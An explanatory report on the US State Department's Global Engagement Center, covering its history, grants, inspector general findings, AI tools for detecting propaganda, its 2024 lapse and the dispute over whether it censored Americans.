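# The Global Engagement Center's record and the US capacity to counter AI-enabled propaganda since its closure

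## What was the Global Engagement Center, and how did it end?

The Global Engagement Center (GEC) was the US State Department office responsible from 2016 for leading the federal government's work against foreign propaganda, at first from terrorist groups and soon from rival states as well. Congress let its legal authority expire on December 23, 2024. Part of its work passed to a smaller office, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference hub (R/FIMI), which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed on April 16, 2025. Supporters in both parties thought the GEC was important for countering Russia and China. Its critics, mostly Republicans, believed it had strayed into policing what Americans say.

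Disinformation is false or misleading information created or spread to deceive. Propaganda is a wider term for information, whether true, partly true or false, that is meant to advance an actor's interests by influencing an audience. An influence operation is an organised campaign, often with a hidden sponsor, to change what an audience believes or does. When the people behind such a campaign use AI to produce text, images, audio or video, to create or run fake accounts, or to target audiences, the result is AI-enabled propaganda.

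A fair example is Moldova in late 2024, when voters chose a president and decided whether to endorse entry into the European Union. FedScoop's *Can the Global Engagement Center make the case for itself?* reported outside observers' estimate that the Kremlin spent tens of millions of dollars to sway both votes. The money went on disinformation, deepfakes (realistic AI-generated audio or video) and hack-and-leak operations, in which intruders steal private files and publish them. The GEC usually responded to such campaigns with exposure, which meant publicly naming the operation and the state or group behind it so that audiences, platforms and governments could react. The pro-Western candidate won and the referendum passed. GEC officials cited Moldova as evidence of their impact, though Carrie Goux, the acting deputy coordinator, conceded that it is hard to connect what happens online to a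 political outcome.

### From terrorist messaging to state propaganda

The GEC was the fourth in a line of State Department offices, and the first three dealt with terrorism. *Global Engagement Center*, a background paper by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces the line to the Counterterrorism Communication Center, which opened in the summer of 2006 to coordinate messaging between agencies. The Global Strategic Engagement Center replaced it in 2008. Neither had dedicated funding in law. The Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications followed in 2010 with its own funding, and a 2011 executive order gave it a formal basis.

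On March 14, 2016, President Obama revoked that earlier order and told the Secretary of State to establish the GEC (Obama, 2016, *Executive Order 13721*). Its job was to coordinate government communications "directed at foreign audiences abroad" against the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other violent extremists. The order does not mention Russia, China or any other state as a target.

In December 2016, Congress extended the GEC's purpose to cover propaganda and disinformation from foreign states as well as non-state groups. It did so in section 1287 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2017, the annual defence policy law. The section came from legislation written by Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Portman recalled its origin at a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Global Engagement Center* (2020).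 The section also gave the office power to hire and make grants, which Obama's order had not, and would close the office eight years after enactment unless Congress acted again.

In August 2018 Congress amended the section to require the GEC to "direct" and "lead" the work of other agencies as well as coordinate it, and to measure its own results. Inspectors later found that the GEC mostly supported other agencies' work.

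The GEC's mandate covered propaganda from foreign sources, and the office was to promote its own fact-based narratives to audiences outside the United States. Congress also barred it from spending money on anything other than countering foreign propaganda and misinformation. In the later quarrel over censorship, The Federalist's *Government-Funded Censors Violated Congress’s Mandate To Target Only Foreign ‘Disinformation’* (2023) accused the office of breaking that rule. But the functions Congress listed included helping to answer disinformation directed at the United States itself, and the statute gave no clear instruction for a story that started in Moscow and that Americans then repeated to one another. The State Department said that the GEC worked overseas and took steps to keep data on Americans out of its searches.

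### What the office did

The fullest description of the GEC at work is *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022), by the State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits and inspects the department's offices. The inspectors found that the GEC had nine divisions. Four each covered one threat: Russia, China, Iran or terrorism. The other five handled analytics and research, technology, policy and planning, resources, and relations with other agencies and governments.

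The analytics division, which had 43 contractors and no permanent government employees, collected social media posts and other open material and wrote reports on it. In one method, text similarity, software searched many accounts or outlets for the same or nearly the same wording, which can be a sign of coordination. Analysts then read the much smaller set of matches. FedScoop obtained studies that used this method under freedom of information law. One examined Czech outlets linked to disinformation, and another examined how Chinese state media articles about Xinjiang spread to publications outside China.

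The GEC made some of its findings public. *The Pillars of Russia's Disinformation and Propaganda Ecosystem*, published in August 2020, drew on open reporting to identify Russian proxy sites and describe their tactics. It was written for foreign governments, journalists and researchers, and outside partners told the inspectors that it had helped their work. The GEC also practised "pre-bunking", or warning people about a false claim or a propaganda network before it has reached many of them.

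The GEC did much of its other work through grants. At the time of the inspection it was managing about $47 million in 17 active awards, and in fiscal 2021 it gave embassies another $7.4 million for local projects. It also ran competitions in Asia, Africa and Europe, called Tech Challenges, that awarded funding for new tools. A Taiwanese winner offered a free tool for detecting disinformation in text and web links, and an Israeli winner built a platform to spot manipulated images. The GEC worked more directly with foreign governments. Officials in the department's regional bureaus credited it with helping vulnerable countries detect and answer Russian-linked disinformation around national elections, and with building a partnership with Australia.

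The GEC had 167 people when inspectors counted its staff: 36 in permanent civil service or foreign service positions, 14 temporary staff and detailees, and 117 contractors.

The GEC's budget grew quickly from a low base. Its last predecessor had about $6 million in fiscal 2015; the GEC had about $16 million in 2016 and an estimated $32 million in 2017. Congress also allowed the Secretary of Defense to transfer up to $60 million a year in fiscal 2017 and 2018. The State Department was slow to use this option, and Portman and Murphy publicly complained about the delay. By fiscal 2020 the budget was $74.26 million. President Trump requested $138 million for the following year, an increase that Portman supported and described as more than double. In its final year the GEC had about 120 staff and $61 million.

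### How the legal authority lapsed

The GEC's eight-year term was due to end on December 23, 2024, and through that year the State Department lobbied for an extension while senior House Republicans argued against one. In July, House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Michael McCaul and two of his subcommittee chairs, Brian Mast and Darrell Issa, sent their objections to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. They pointed to lawsuits that accused the GEC of helping to get Americans' posts removed, partly through the Election Integrity Partnership, a Stanford-led research consortium that tracked election rumours in 2020. They also doubted that the office was worth keeping, writing that its reports repeated what think tanks had said for years and that the intelligence agencies already covered the subject.

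Some supporters partly agreed. Mark Montgomery, a former Senate staff member who wanted the GEC to continue, told FedScoop that it had made a mistake in choosing its partners and that Blinken should admit it and move on.

*Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that members of Congress proposed extending the GEC through fiscal 2031 while working on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. Some versions tried to address the censorship complaint by requiring the Secretary of State to keep grants from groups likely to engage in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship of domestic speech, and to certify this to Congress before any money went out. The final bill included neither the extension nor these conditions.

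The GEC got a second chance on December 17, when Representative Tom Cole introduced a stopgap spending bill that would have extended it by one year, to December 23, 2025. The House took no further action on the bill. On December 21 Congress enacted a different spending bill without the extension, and the GEC's authority expired two days later.

The GEC's legal authority to exist ended, but its money remained, which made a successor possible. Several accounts, including Rubio's, instead describe this as Congress ending the office's funding. Montgomery told CyberScoop in *State Department’s disinformation office to close after funding nixed in NDAA* (2024) that the outcome was puzzling because Republicans were about to control the department and both chambers, so they could have kept the office and reshaped it.

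### R/FIMI and its closure

The State Department had prepared for the lapse. On December 6 it sent four congressional committees a notice, which the Washington Examiner later obtained and reported in *State Department documents reveal secret plans to route ‘censorship’ office*. If Congress did not extend the GEC, 51 employees and $29.4 million would move to a new hub under the Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy. Other staff and $18.2 million would move to eight bureaus and one other office. Thirty-two GEC projects would expire or close out. According to a person familiar with the plan, the hub would not have the GEC's power to make grants.

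Later reporting is fairly consistent with the staff figure of 51. The Hill's *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking foreign disinformation* reports that about 50 employees moved. The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that the hub had 40 staff on the day it closed and that the department had dismissed about 80 contractors the month before. With contractors included, the hub seems larger than the figure of 51 suggests, and the plan set aside $16 million for contract staff. The $29.4 million is weaker evidence of what R/FIMI actually spent, because it is a planned allocation from before the hub opened.

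On the morning of April 16, 2025, Rubio put the remaining 40 employees on paid leave as a first step to removing them from the department. In his official statement, he said the office had cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and had spent millions to "silence and censor" Americans. The $50 million figure is much closer to the old GEC's budget than to the hub's. Reuters noted, in a report KSL ran as *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*, that the statement gave no details of how the silencing had worked.

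Rubio (2025) set out his case against the GEC in an article for The Federalist the same day. He wrote that the GEC had sent social media companies lists of thousands of accounts and had flagged content through the Election Integrity Partnership. He also said that State Department money had gone to the Global Disinformation Index and NewsGuard, whose ratings could cause conservative outlets to lose their advertising. He described R/FIMI as the GEC under a new name, "with the same roster of employees", and a way around Congress's decision. More broadly, he argued that government should not choose anyone to judge what counts as disinformation, and that the proper answer to a false narrative is a true one.

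The charge that the GEC was only renamed is partly right, since many of the same people kept working on much of the same subject. But some GEC staff were to go elsewhere, and the hub was to have no power to make new grants, which had prompted much of the complaint about censorship. (Rubio did write that one GEC grantee or contractor continued to receive money after the lapse.) Rubio's account of the GEC's history is less accurate. He presented its 2016 turn towards countering state propaganda as a deliberate response to Trump's election, but a Republican and a Democrat had written the law together. He also sat on the subcommittee that held the friendly 2020 hearing, and attended it.

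In an interview that week, he said the department would "go back and prove" that its spending had led to particular Americans losing their accounts, but that he already knew enough to act without waiting for that proof. Two officials told the New York Times that Darren Beattie, the acting under secretary who organised the dismissals, had been searching the emails of current and former staff for evidence of censorship.

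Mast, by then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed the closure. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), he promised permanent First Amendment safeguards in law so that the State Department could not censor Americans again. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said Trump was ceding "the global information space" to adversaries and counted the dismantling of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, as part of the same retreat. Ned Price, a former State Department spokesman, called Rubio's portrayal of the office misleading in a post cited in an Associated Press report that Newsday carried.

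Critics of the closure described different losses. Issue One, a group that campaigns on democracy and technology, treated the hub as a defence against interference inside the United States, and cited more than 50 false narratives that it said China, Russia and Iran had aimed at Americans that year. James Rubin, who ran the GEC under President Biden, also called the closure "unilateral disarmament", but he said his staff had worked against Russian and Chinese operations in Latin America, Europe and Africa, and had made no efforts inside the United States.

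## How well did it do its job, and could it deal with AI?

Other agencies and foreign governments valued some of the GEC's work, especially on Russia and China. But it never led the government's effort as the law required, and it could not show what its work achieved. Its AI tools dealt mainly with text, and a month before its authority lapsed it still could not work on audio and visual disinformation.

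Most of the evidence comes from the OIG, which reviewed the GEC three times between 2020 and 2022. It mainly examined management: whether grants complied with the law, who supervised them, and whether the office planned and evaluated its work. It did not measure the GEC's effect on foreign audiences, and it put some findings in a classified annex.

### Grants and their supervision

Grants made up about three-quarters of the money the GEC committed in fiscal 2018. The State Department OIG's *Audit of Global Engagement Center Federal Assistance Award Management and Monitoring* (2020) covers all 39 awards from that year, worth $58.6 million. The auditors compared each award's stated purpose with the four purposes Congress had allowed, which included supporting local independent media and analysing foreign propaganda tactics. They found that 38 of the 39 matched.

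The exception was an award for work on Iran, and it seems to have come from a mix-up. One organisation had applied both to the GEC and to the department's Near East bureau. The GEC took the award's objectives from the application it had received, which asked for only $500,000, but took the title, purpose and $1.4 million budget from the bureau's. The recipient pointed out the apparent error a month later, but nobody corrected it. The GEC suspended the award in May 2019 for a different reason, after the project's Twitter account criticised human rights workers, academics and journalists, including US citizens. The auditors did not judge whether those tweets broke the terms of the award.

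They then tested ten of the awards, worth $34.6 million, in more detail.

| Problem | Awards affected, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment contained errors | 3 |
| Monitoring plan lacked required elements | 9 |
| Monitoring plan did not match the final scope of work | 9 |
| Recipient's reports listed activities without linking them to any measure of performance | 4 |
| Recipient said the GEC had never asked a question about its reports | 5 |
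| File lacked the required written assessment of the recipient's reports | 10 |

The rates apply only to those ten awards, and the other 29 may have been better or worse. The monitoring plans that didn't match the work had been written for the applicants' original proposals, and the GEC kept them after negotiating different work. Several plans also lacked a baseline measurement from before the project began, so the GEC could not have known whether anything had changed. The auditors found much less wrong with the spending, which they judged generally necessary and reasonable.

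The GEC had too few experienced staff to manage its awards. Only one of its grants officers could sign awards above $250,000, so that person handled 38 of the 39 awards. A hiring freeze across the State Department lasted from January 2017 to May 2018. GEC officials also blamed the Pentagon, which transferred $20 million at the very end of the fiscal year and then asked to approve many details. The State Department's Office of Inspector General agreed that the freeze and the Pentagon's demands had caused difficulties, but said the late money affected only six of the 39 awards. The GEC should in any case have finished tasks such as risk assessments before the awards began.

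In April 2020 the GEC adopted a manual for managing grants, and by August the State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) had closed the OIG's main recommendations. But the manual created a new problem by requiring every award to include a clause that told the recipient to submit its workplan to a "project officer" for approval. The OIG's *Management Assistance Report* (2022) found that on four of the five Iran-related awards it examined, the clause gave this power to contractors. Federal rules reserve such approvals for government employees because they commit the government to the work.

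In two cases a contractor went further and asked recipients to produce content on particular Iranian themes. The government official assigned to the awards said the resulting messages contradicted department strategy. The contractor had left that official out of the correspondence, so the official could not intervene.

The State Department OIG's *Management Assistance Report* made nine recommendations. Its online record lists seven as implemented, including a process to keep government powers with government employees in future. The OIG also recommended that the GEC identify which contractors already held such powers and transfer those powers to employees, but it closed these two recommendations without the GEC carrying them out.

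### Leading in law, supporting in practice

The State Department's Office of Inspector General inspected the whole Global Engagement Center (GEC) between August 2021 and March 2022, mostly remotely, through interviews, staff questionnaires and documents. Its central finding was that the GEC supported other agencies' efforts against propaganda rather than leading and coordinating them, as the law required. The GEC's senior leaders confirmed this.

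Some of the reasons were outside the GEC's control. The Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had started their own efforts, and some agencies had competing mandates and far more money. The National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, had not yet decided who should do what. Senior State Department officials did not push for the GEC to lead, and many people in other agencies still associated it with its predecessor, which had a bad reputation.

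The GEC's position was weak. It was supposed to direct other agencies' work in this field, including the Pentagon's, but the Secretary of Defense had full discretion over whether to transfer money to it. In fiscal 2019 the GEC asked for $60 million and received $5 million.

The inspectors also found causes inside the office. As its mission grew, the GEC had added teams without a clear way to set priorities among them. On paper, the team that dealt with other agencies belonged to the policy and planning division, but in practice the two worked separately and sometimes duplicated the work of the Russia, China, Iran and terrorism teams. A reorganisation in January 2021 mostly formalised what already existed. The inspectors also listed the lack of permanent leadership as an internal cause, as the GEC had gone without a presidentially appointed head for nearly half its life. It seems a little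 unfair to call that internal, because the GEC could not appoint its own head.

Contractors made up 70 percent of the staff because the GEC had limited power to hire in its early days. Some staff were uneasy that contractors were deciding to publish reports without approval from a government employee. One acting deputy supervised the analytics division's contractors every day while also overseeing six other divisions. GEC staff also filed 26 workplace discrimination and harassment complaints between February 2020 and October 2021, a number the department's civil rights office considered high for an office of that size.

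The GEC's lack of evaluation was the weakness that mattered most for judging it. Congress had required it to measure its results since 2018, but it had no comprehensive plan for doing so. Most of its evaluations concerned counterterrorism, which accounted for only two of its ten strategic objectives. Contractors coordinated the evaluations but could not make decisions, and the GEC's leaders were slow to answer them. The GEC also sent $8.5 million to 34 embassies in fiscal 2020 and 2021, but it had no system for finding out what the money had achieved and had not asked the embassies for the data.

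The inspectors described the GEC's legal mandate as clear, but the GEC did not have the money, permanent leadership or support from senior officials to use its authority. The Washington Times (2022), however, reported the inspection as finding that the GEC "still lacks the authority to carry out its mission".

The GEC agreed with all 18 of the inspectors' recommendations. The OIG labelled them "resolved", which meant only that the GEC had agreed to act. The OIG later recorded at least four as implemented. These covered carrying out the GEC's strategy, tracking the results of embassy awards, and the security officers and system documents for its analytics platforms. The OIG closed another, to reassess and realign the office's structure, after accepting an alternative. The GEC was therefore probably better run in 2024 than when the inspectors reviewed it, although new procedures for collecting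 results are not evidence that the results were good.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, addressed the subject three months before the GEC's authority lapsed. Its report, *Foreign Disinformation* (2024), drew on interviews with officials and agency documents to describe how the State Department, the Pentagon and Homeland Security define and detect foreign disinformation. The report did not evaluate the GEC's performance, and its account of the office's work relied largely on what GEC officials told GAO. It noted that recent reports had questioned whether the government had a clear lead agency. GAO planned to examine that question, and how well agencies coordinated, in a second report due in 2025.

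### What other agencies thought of the work

The inspectors were more positive about what the GEC produced. Most of the people they interviewed inside and outside the department praised its work, especially that of the Russia and China teams, which interviewees found competent and quick to respond to requests. The inspectors singled out the 2020 report on Russia's propaganda system as a success, and several officials hoped for more like it. The inspectors also praised the Tech Challenges. Besides the winners in Taiwan and Israel, these competitions funded projects in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and South Africa, whose developers planned to combine their tools to counter false claims about vaccines.

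This praise is useful, but it is stronger evidence that the GEC helped its partners than that it harmed its adversaries. The people interviewed could judge the service they received more easily than its effect on audiences abroad.

Opinions of the analytics division's reports were mixed. One regional office praised a report on troll farms (groups that post deceptive or inflammatory messages in bulk) in El Salvador. Another agency received a report on the origins of COVID-19 with so little context that it had to ask a different GEC team for two pages explaining the data. The Russia, China, Iran and terrorism teams requested many of these reports but did not see them before publication. The division's leaders said this protected the analysis from outside pressure. During the inspection, the GEC changed the process so that the teams could comment on drafts.

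### The AI tools

The GEC was paying for AI well before chatbots became popular. One of the 2018 awards in the grants audit gave about $3 million to an organisation that promised an "automated disinformation mapping, early warning, and prediction mechanism" for Russian campaigns in central and eastern Europe and the Balkans. Another recipient, working in the Baltic states and Moldova, was to monitor the media with Exovera, a commercial AI platform. Another award paid for tools to spot stories as they began to spread, divide audiences into groups, and generate messages in reply. The auditors checked how the GEC managed its awards but did not test whether the technology worked.

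For its own analysis, the GEC relied on text similarity, the search for matching wording that it used to study Czech outlets and Chinese state media. In a common version of the method, software counts how often each word appears in a text and treats the counts as a list of numbers, called a vector. It then compares two texts, A and B, with this formula:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The numerator multiplies the two texts' counts for each word and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths keeps long texts from scoring highly just for being long. The score runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

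If one website publishes "American laboratories in Ukraine are making a virus" and another publishes "American laboratories in Ukraine made a virus", the sentences have eight and seven words and share six, so their similarity score is 6 / √(8 × 7), or about 0.80. An analyst still has to work out why two texts match, because honest newspapers also reprint the same news agency stories.

This simple version misses text that has been thoroughly reworded. "US labs near Kyiv are creating a disease" makes almost the same claim as the original sentence but scores only 0.25 against it. Newer versions catch more of these cases by using a language model to compare meanings instead of words. This matters for AI-enabled propaganda because a chatbot can rewrite one story hundreds of times at very little cost.

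FedScoop reported that the GEC also worked on detecting AI-made profile pictures. These are useful for fake accounts because an image search may find the original of a stolen photograph, but a generated face has no original. Detectors learn to recognise small regularities that an image generator leaves behind, and they need regular retraining because a new generator may leave different ones. The GEC planned further detectors for video and for images from Stable Diffusion, a program released in 2022 that makes pictures from written descriptions.

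The GEC had made little progress on AI by the time it closed. In November 2024 it acknowledged that it could not yet work on audio and visual disinformation. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who specialises in detecting deepfakes, considered its research largely obsolete by then. The GEC had found little use of deepfakes in 2022 and 2023, which may be why it did not move faster. But it had few means of detecting deepfakes, so it may have missed some.

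The GEC held its data on two analytics platforms, one for US agencies and one for foreign partners. State Department OIG found that neither had the required security risk assessment or official authorisation to operate. The security officers responsible for the platforms did not know there were two. The GEC had not completed privacy assessments for them either, so it had no formal analysis of how they handled personal information.

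### Did exposure work? The case of Moldova

The GEC's success was hard to prove. Its officials cited Moldova's 2024 votes as evidence of their impact, and the GEC had exposed Russian networks beforehand. But it did not claim to have proof that this caused the pro-Western result in either vote, including the referendum, which passed by less than one percentage point.

For exposure to change an election, voters, journalists, platforms or the government must notice the warning and act on it, for example by removing accounts or distrusting a story. Fewer people must believe the propaganda as a result, and some of them must vote differently. The referendum was so close that a tiny effect on votes could have decided it. But an ordinary opinion poll could not have detected an effect that small, and it would have been hard to separate from the work of Moldova's own authorities, journalists and campaigners,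 who were fighting the same operation at the same time.

FedScoop raised Georgia with the GEC as a counterexample. Georgia voted in the same autumn, and the ruling Georgian Dream party, widely seen as friendlier to Moscow, kept power. If Moldova counts as evidence that exposure works, Georgia should count as evidence against it, but neither case is strong evidence. Moldova's government wanted help against Russian interference and Georgia's had much less interest in it, so the difference in results may owe more to the governments than to the GEC.

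The GEC could have measured the earlier steps more easily than the votes. It could have recorded how many people visited a Russian site or followed its accounts before and after the GEC exposed it, and compared the change with the change at similar sites it had not named. The GEC did claim that its 2020 report had significantly reduced the reach of Russian proxy sites on social media. The inspectors attributed this claim to the GEC and gave no figures to support it.

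## Did it censor Americans?

Rubio gave censorship as his reason for closing R/FIMI. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that sues for government records, quotes him telling a cabinet meeting two weeks later that the State Department had an office "whose job it was to censor Americans".

The strongest form of the charge is that the GEC censored Americans through private groups, whether or not any official ordered a post deleted. The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing lawful speech, including false speech, but it does not bind private companies. A social media company can remove a post, and an advertiser can avoid a website, for almost any reason. Critics say that because the GEC could not act against American outlets itself, it paid and promoted private groups that did, and sent tips about election posts to researchers who reported posts to social media companies. Representative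 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said it had used a "shadowy network of grantees and sub-grantees" to censor Americans.

The censorship charge combines three claims that need different evidence: that the GEC's grants supported groups whose ratings caused American news sites to lose advertising, that it flagged Americans' posts for removal, and that it monitored Americans despite its foreign mandate.

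### Grants to groups that rate news sites

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) sells advertising companies a list of news sites it considers likely to carry disinformation. NewsGuard's journalists score sites for reliability, and advertisers can use the scores to decide which sites to avoid. In its July letter to Blinken, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) noted that both groups openly say these products help advertisers avoid low-rated sites. The committee described the sites that lose advertising as usually conservative.

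The House Committee on Small Business (2024) spent 14 months investigating government support for such groups and published an interim staff report that September. It concluded that the GEC had "circumvented its strict international mandate" by funding detection tools, helping to develop them, and promoting them to companies that could restrict speech inside the United States.

The largest sum in this dispute is an award of more than $6 million to Park Advisors, a private firm. America First Legal, a conservative legal group that sued the GEC for records, cites the committee's finding that Park passed some of this money to GDI, NewsGuard and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. But the rating groups received only part of the $6 million, because Park also tested tools, ran an online platform called Disinfo Cloud for US and allied governments, and worked on the Tech Challenges that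 the OIG praised.

NewsGuard also worked directly for the government. The Blaze, a conservative outlet critical of the ratings, reports that NewsGuard and two other firms won a $25,000 contract from the State Department and the Pentagon in 2020 to identify online sources of false stories about COVID-19.

NewsGuard's Misinformation Fingerprints, which America First Legal describes as an AI tool for monitoring misinformation, shows why it was hard to limit this work to use abroad. Two days after the 2020 election, NewsGuard's general manager emailed samples to Park's director and to officials from the State Department, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon. Software that recognises a false story about vaccines on a Russian website can recognise the same story on an American one, so money spent improving it for use abroad may also improve it for use at home. The Small Business Committee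 found "no firewall in place" to prevent this.

The GEC replied that it had supported GDI only to identify disinformation abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee answered that a grant for foreign work can free an organisation's other funds for domestic work. It also doubted that a group could be reliable overseas if it misjudged so many American outlets. This is a fair criticism of the GEC's choice of partner, but choosing a poor partner is not censorship.

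The GEC also handled the complaint badly. The National Endowment for Democracy, a private body that Congress funds to support democracy abroad, stopped funding GDI after learning about its ratings of American outlets. But Daniel Kimmage, the GEC's principal deputy coordinator, would not tell Congress that the GEC's funding of GDI had been a mistake. The GEC appeared to be supporting Code for Africa as well, which had adapted GDI's rating method for African news sites.

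The evidence that GEC money caused American sites to lose advertising is weaker. The Small Business Committee's four findings include no example of a site that lost advertising because of a GEC award, and no figure for losses. Its staff wrote that much of the GEC's work was "reputable on its face" and that it had affected American businesses "intentionally or not".

The State Department is partly responsible for this gap. The Small Business Committee first asked for award records in June 2023 and received two heavily redacted lists of recipients. After a subpoena a year later, the department said it would need about 21 months to produce the rest. By July 2024, it had given the House Foreign Affairs Committee its grant documents for GDI but not those for NewsGuard.

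### The election tips and the "GEC Files"

The Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) recorded rumours in a shared database as "tickets", each of which described a rumour and linked to posts about it. Its own analysts, mainly Stanford students, created most of the tickets, but outside bodies, including the GEC, could also submit them. The analysts assessed each ticket and reported some of the posts to social media companies.

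On August 21, 2026, Sarah Rogers, the Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy, published documents about this arrangement in a 19-post thread on X. She presented them as the "GEC Files" that Rubio had promised 16 months earlier. She argued that the GEC wanted to target domestic posts but could not, so it outsourced the work to the EIP, which "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation".

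Renée DiResta replied ten days later in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (2026). She helped lead the EIP, and Congress subpoenaed her and her colleagues over it, so she has a strong interest in the answer. But others can check her figures, because the House Judiciary Committee released the tickets in November 2023.

| DiResta's count | Number |
|---|---|
| Tickets the EIP processed as within its scope | 639 |
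| Tickets the GEC submitted | 15 |
| GEC tickets that named a foreign state outlet or proxy | 13 |
| GEC tickets the EIP ignored | 6 |
| GEC tickets whose content the EIP raised with technology companies | 9 |

According to DiResta, none of the 15 tickets asked for anyone to be censored. The nine that the EIP raised were overwhelmingly about state media. Across the whole EIP project, platforms took no detectable action on 65 percent of the links it reported, labelled 21 percent and removed 13 percent. DiResta gives no separate rates for the GEC's tickets, but she found that much of the content was still online without a label.

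Rogers relied heavily on one ticket, EIP-556, about leaked videos of left-wing activists and federal employees discussing what to do after the election. Edited clips had spread widely, and right-wing media described the meetings as plans for a coup. The GEC analyst who submitted the ticket had found the posts while looking for foreign accounts amplifying stories about election violence. The analyst wrote that "due to potential nexuses with U.S. persons, I am unable to investigate", but warned that foreign media might pick up the story. Three days later the analyst reported that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, had done so.

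This ticket is good evidence for Rogers on one point. An analyst who was not allowed to investigate Americans' posts sent them to a group that could, and that group sometimes reported posts to platforms. But it is one ticket, and the analyst's prediction about foreign media was correct.

Rogers also wrote that the EIP had "tracked nearly half a million Tweets" about the videos. The exact figure, 475,581, comes from a table of estimates in the EIP's final report of how widely different rumours spread. The EIP calculated it after the election from a database of past tweets. The EIP did not send those tweets to Twitter, and the GEC did not send them to the EIP.

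DiResta's count is also limited because a ticket that names a foreign outlet can still contain links to Americans' posts. The 15 tickets referred to 192 links, some of which EIP analysts added as they traced a story. More than a third of the Twitter links came from two accounts, RT and Fort Russ News, both tied to Russia. She does not say how many of the other links were to Americans' posts.

Even a tip about RT can raise a constitutional question. The House Foreign Affairs Committee cited a 1965 Supreme Court ruling that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda. But the Small Business Committee said the rule is that the government cannot force others to censor lawful speech. The tips to the EIP do not seem coercive, since it was free to ignore them and ignored six of the 15.

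The GEC also had a route to the platforms outside the EIP. The House Foreign Affairs Committee cited Kimmage's testimony that the GEC had reported disinformation to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, which then passed it to social media companies. The committee asked for more detail about these contacts. Kimmage had declined to answer several earlier questions because they were at issue in a lawsuit.

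### The emails released in December 2026

State Department emails that Senator Rand Paul released contain a much more direct request. David McAfee (2026) reported in *'This occurred DURING Trump 45'* that in May 2020 a State Department official, Mark Lenzi, listed more than a dozen Twitter accounts that he said the Russian government controlled. Lenzi wanted colleagues to pass them to Twitter "as disinformation accounts to be deleted". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence forwarded the matter to the FBI, and an FBI agent sent it to contacts at Twitter.

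There is no public evidence that Russia controlled any of the accounts, and IBTimes UK's *MAGA Allies Outraged To Discover Shadowy Deep State Censorship Apparatus* (2026) notes that the emails do not prove it did. The owner of one account, FoiaFan, said Twitter had not suspended him. The journalist Matt Taibbi reported in 2023 that many of the accounts Lenzi listed were sceptical of the investigation into Trump and Russia.

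These emails are better evidence of an official seeking removals than any of the GEC's election tickets. They are weaker evidence against the GEC, because McAfee does not identify Lenzi as GEC staff and the emails do not concern the GEC's grants. Trump's appointees ran all three agencies at the time, and the EIP tickets and the $25,000 contract also date from 2020, so this evidence fits poorly with the idea of a Biden-era programme. DiResta says State Department lawyers under Trump approved the GEC's work with the EIP.

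### Did the GEC monitor Americans?

Some critics believe the GEC did more than pass on tips. Tom Fitton, the president of Judicial Watch, accused the "Biden censorship operation" of compiling files on Trump's allies. But he was asking the State Department to release the records, so his statement is not evidence of what they contain. The Blaze presents a trial by NewsGuard and its partners between December 14, 2020 and January 7, 2021 as a test on Americans, citing evidence that The Federalist obtained.

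America First Legal published emails in which the GEC and USAID, the US foreign aid agency, discussed false stories about COVID-19. It also published a January 2021 email in which State Department officials shared alleged "malinformation" (true information presented in a misleading way) with British officials. The exchanges it describes are mostly about sharing information and demonstrating tools, and some are about foreign subjects, such as Moldova's 2020 election. America First Legal calls this a vast censorship operation, but it cites no email in which the GEC asked for the removal of an American's post.

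Ticket EIP-556 partly supports the State Department's assurance that the GEC tried to keep Americans' data out of its searches, since the analyst recognised the limit and stopped investigating. It also shows that a search for foreign activity could bring up Americans' posts. This is hard to avoid when foreign accounts and Americans repeat each other's stories.

The department's assurance would be more convincing if the GEC had completed the privacy assessments that the OIG found missing. The department also did not answer a written question from Congress about whether the GEC had ever identified Americans or American media as sources of disinformation. The GEC funded at least one project that publicly criticised Americans, the Iran project whose award it suspended in 2019.

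### What the courts decided

None of the main lawsuits produced a final ruling on whether the GEC violated the First Amendment. In *Missouri v. Biden*, a federal judge in 2023 issued a temporary pretrial order (a preliminary injunction) against the State Department and other agencies over their dealings with social media companies. The Fifth Circuit appeals court removed the State Department from the order, finding "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship. That ruling partly supports the GEC, but it came before the House released the EIP tickets.

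In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned what remained of the order, in a case by then called *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires showing a harm that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. The court did not decide whether the government had acted unconstitutionally. The State Department was no longer a party to the case.

*Hines v. Stamos*, which America First Legal brought over the EIP's work, was dismissed in the summer of 2026. DiResta writes that years of evidence-gathering had not shown that the EIP caused the plaintiffs' posts to be censored. Another court rejected a case against the GEC as a "shotgun pleading", a complaint too poorly organised to show which facts support which claim.

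The GEC's critics did better in *Daily Wire v. State Department*. Texas, The Daily Wire and the publisher of The Federalist sued in December 2023 over the GEC's support for GDI and NewsGuard. They settled with the Trump administration in April 2026 through a court-enforceable agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Consent Decree* (2026).

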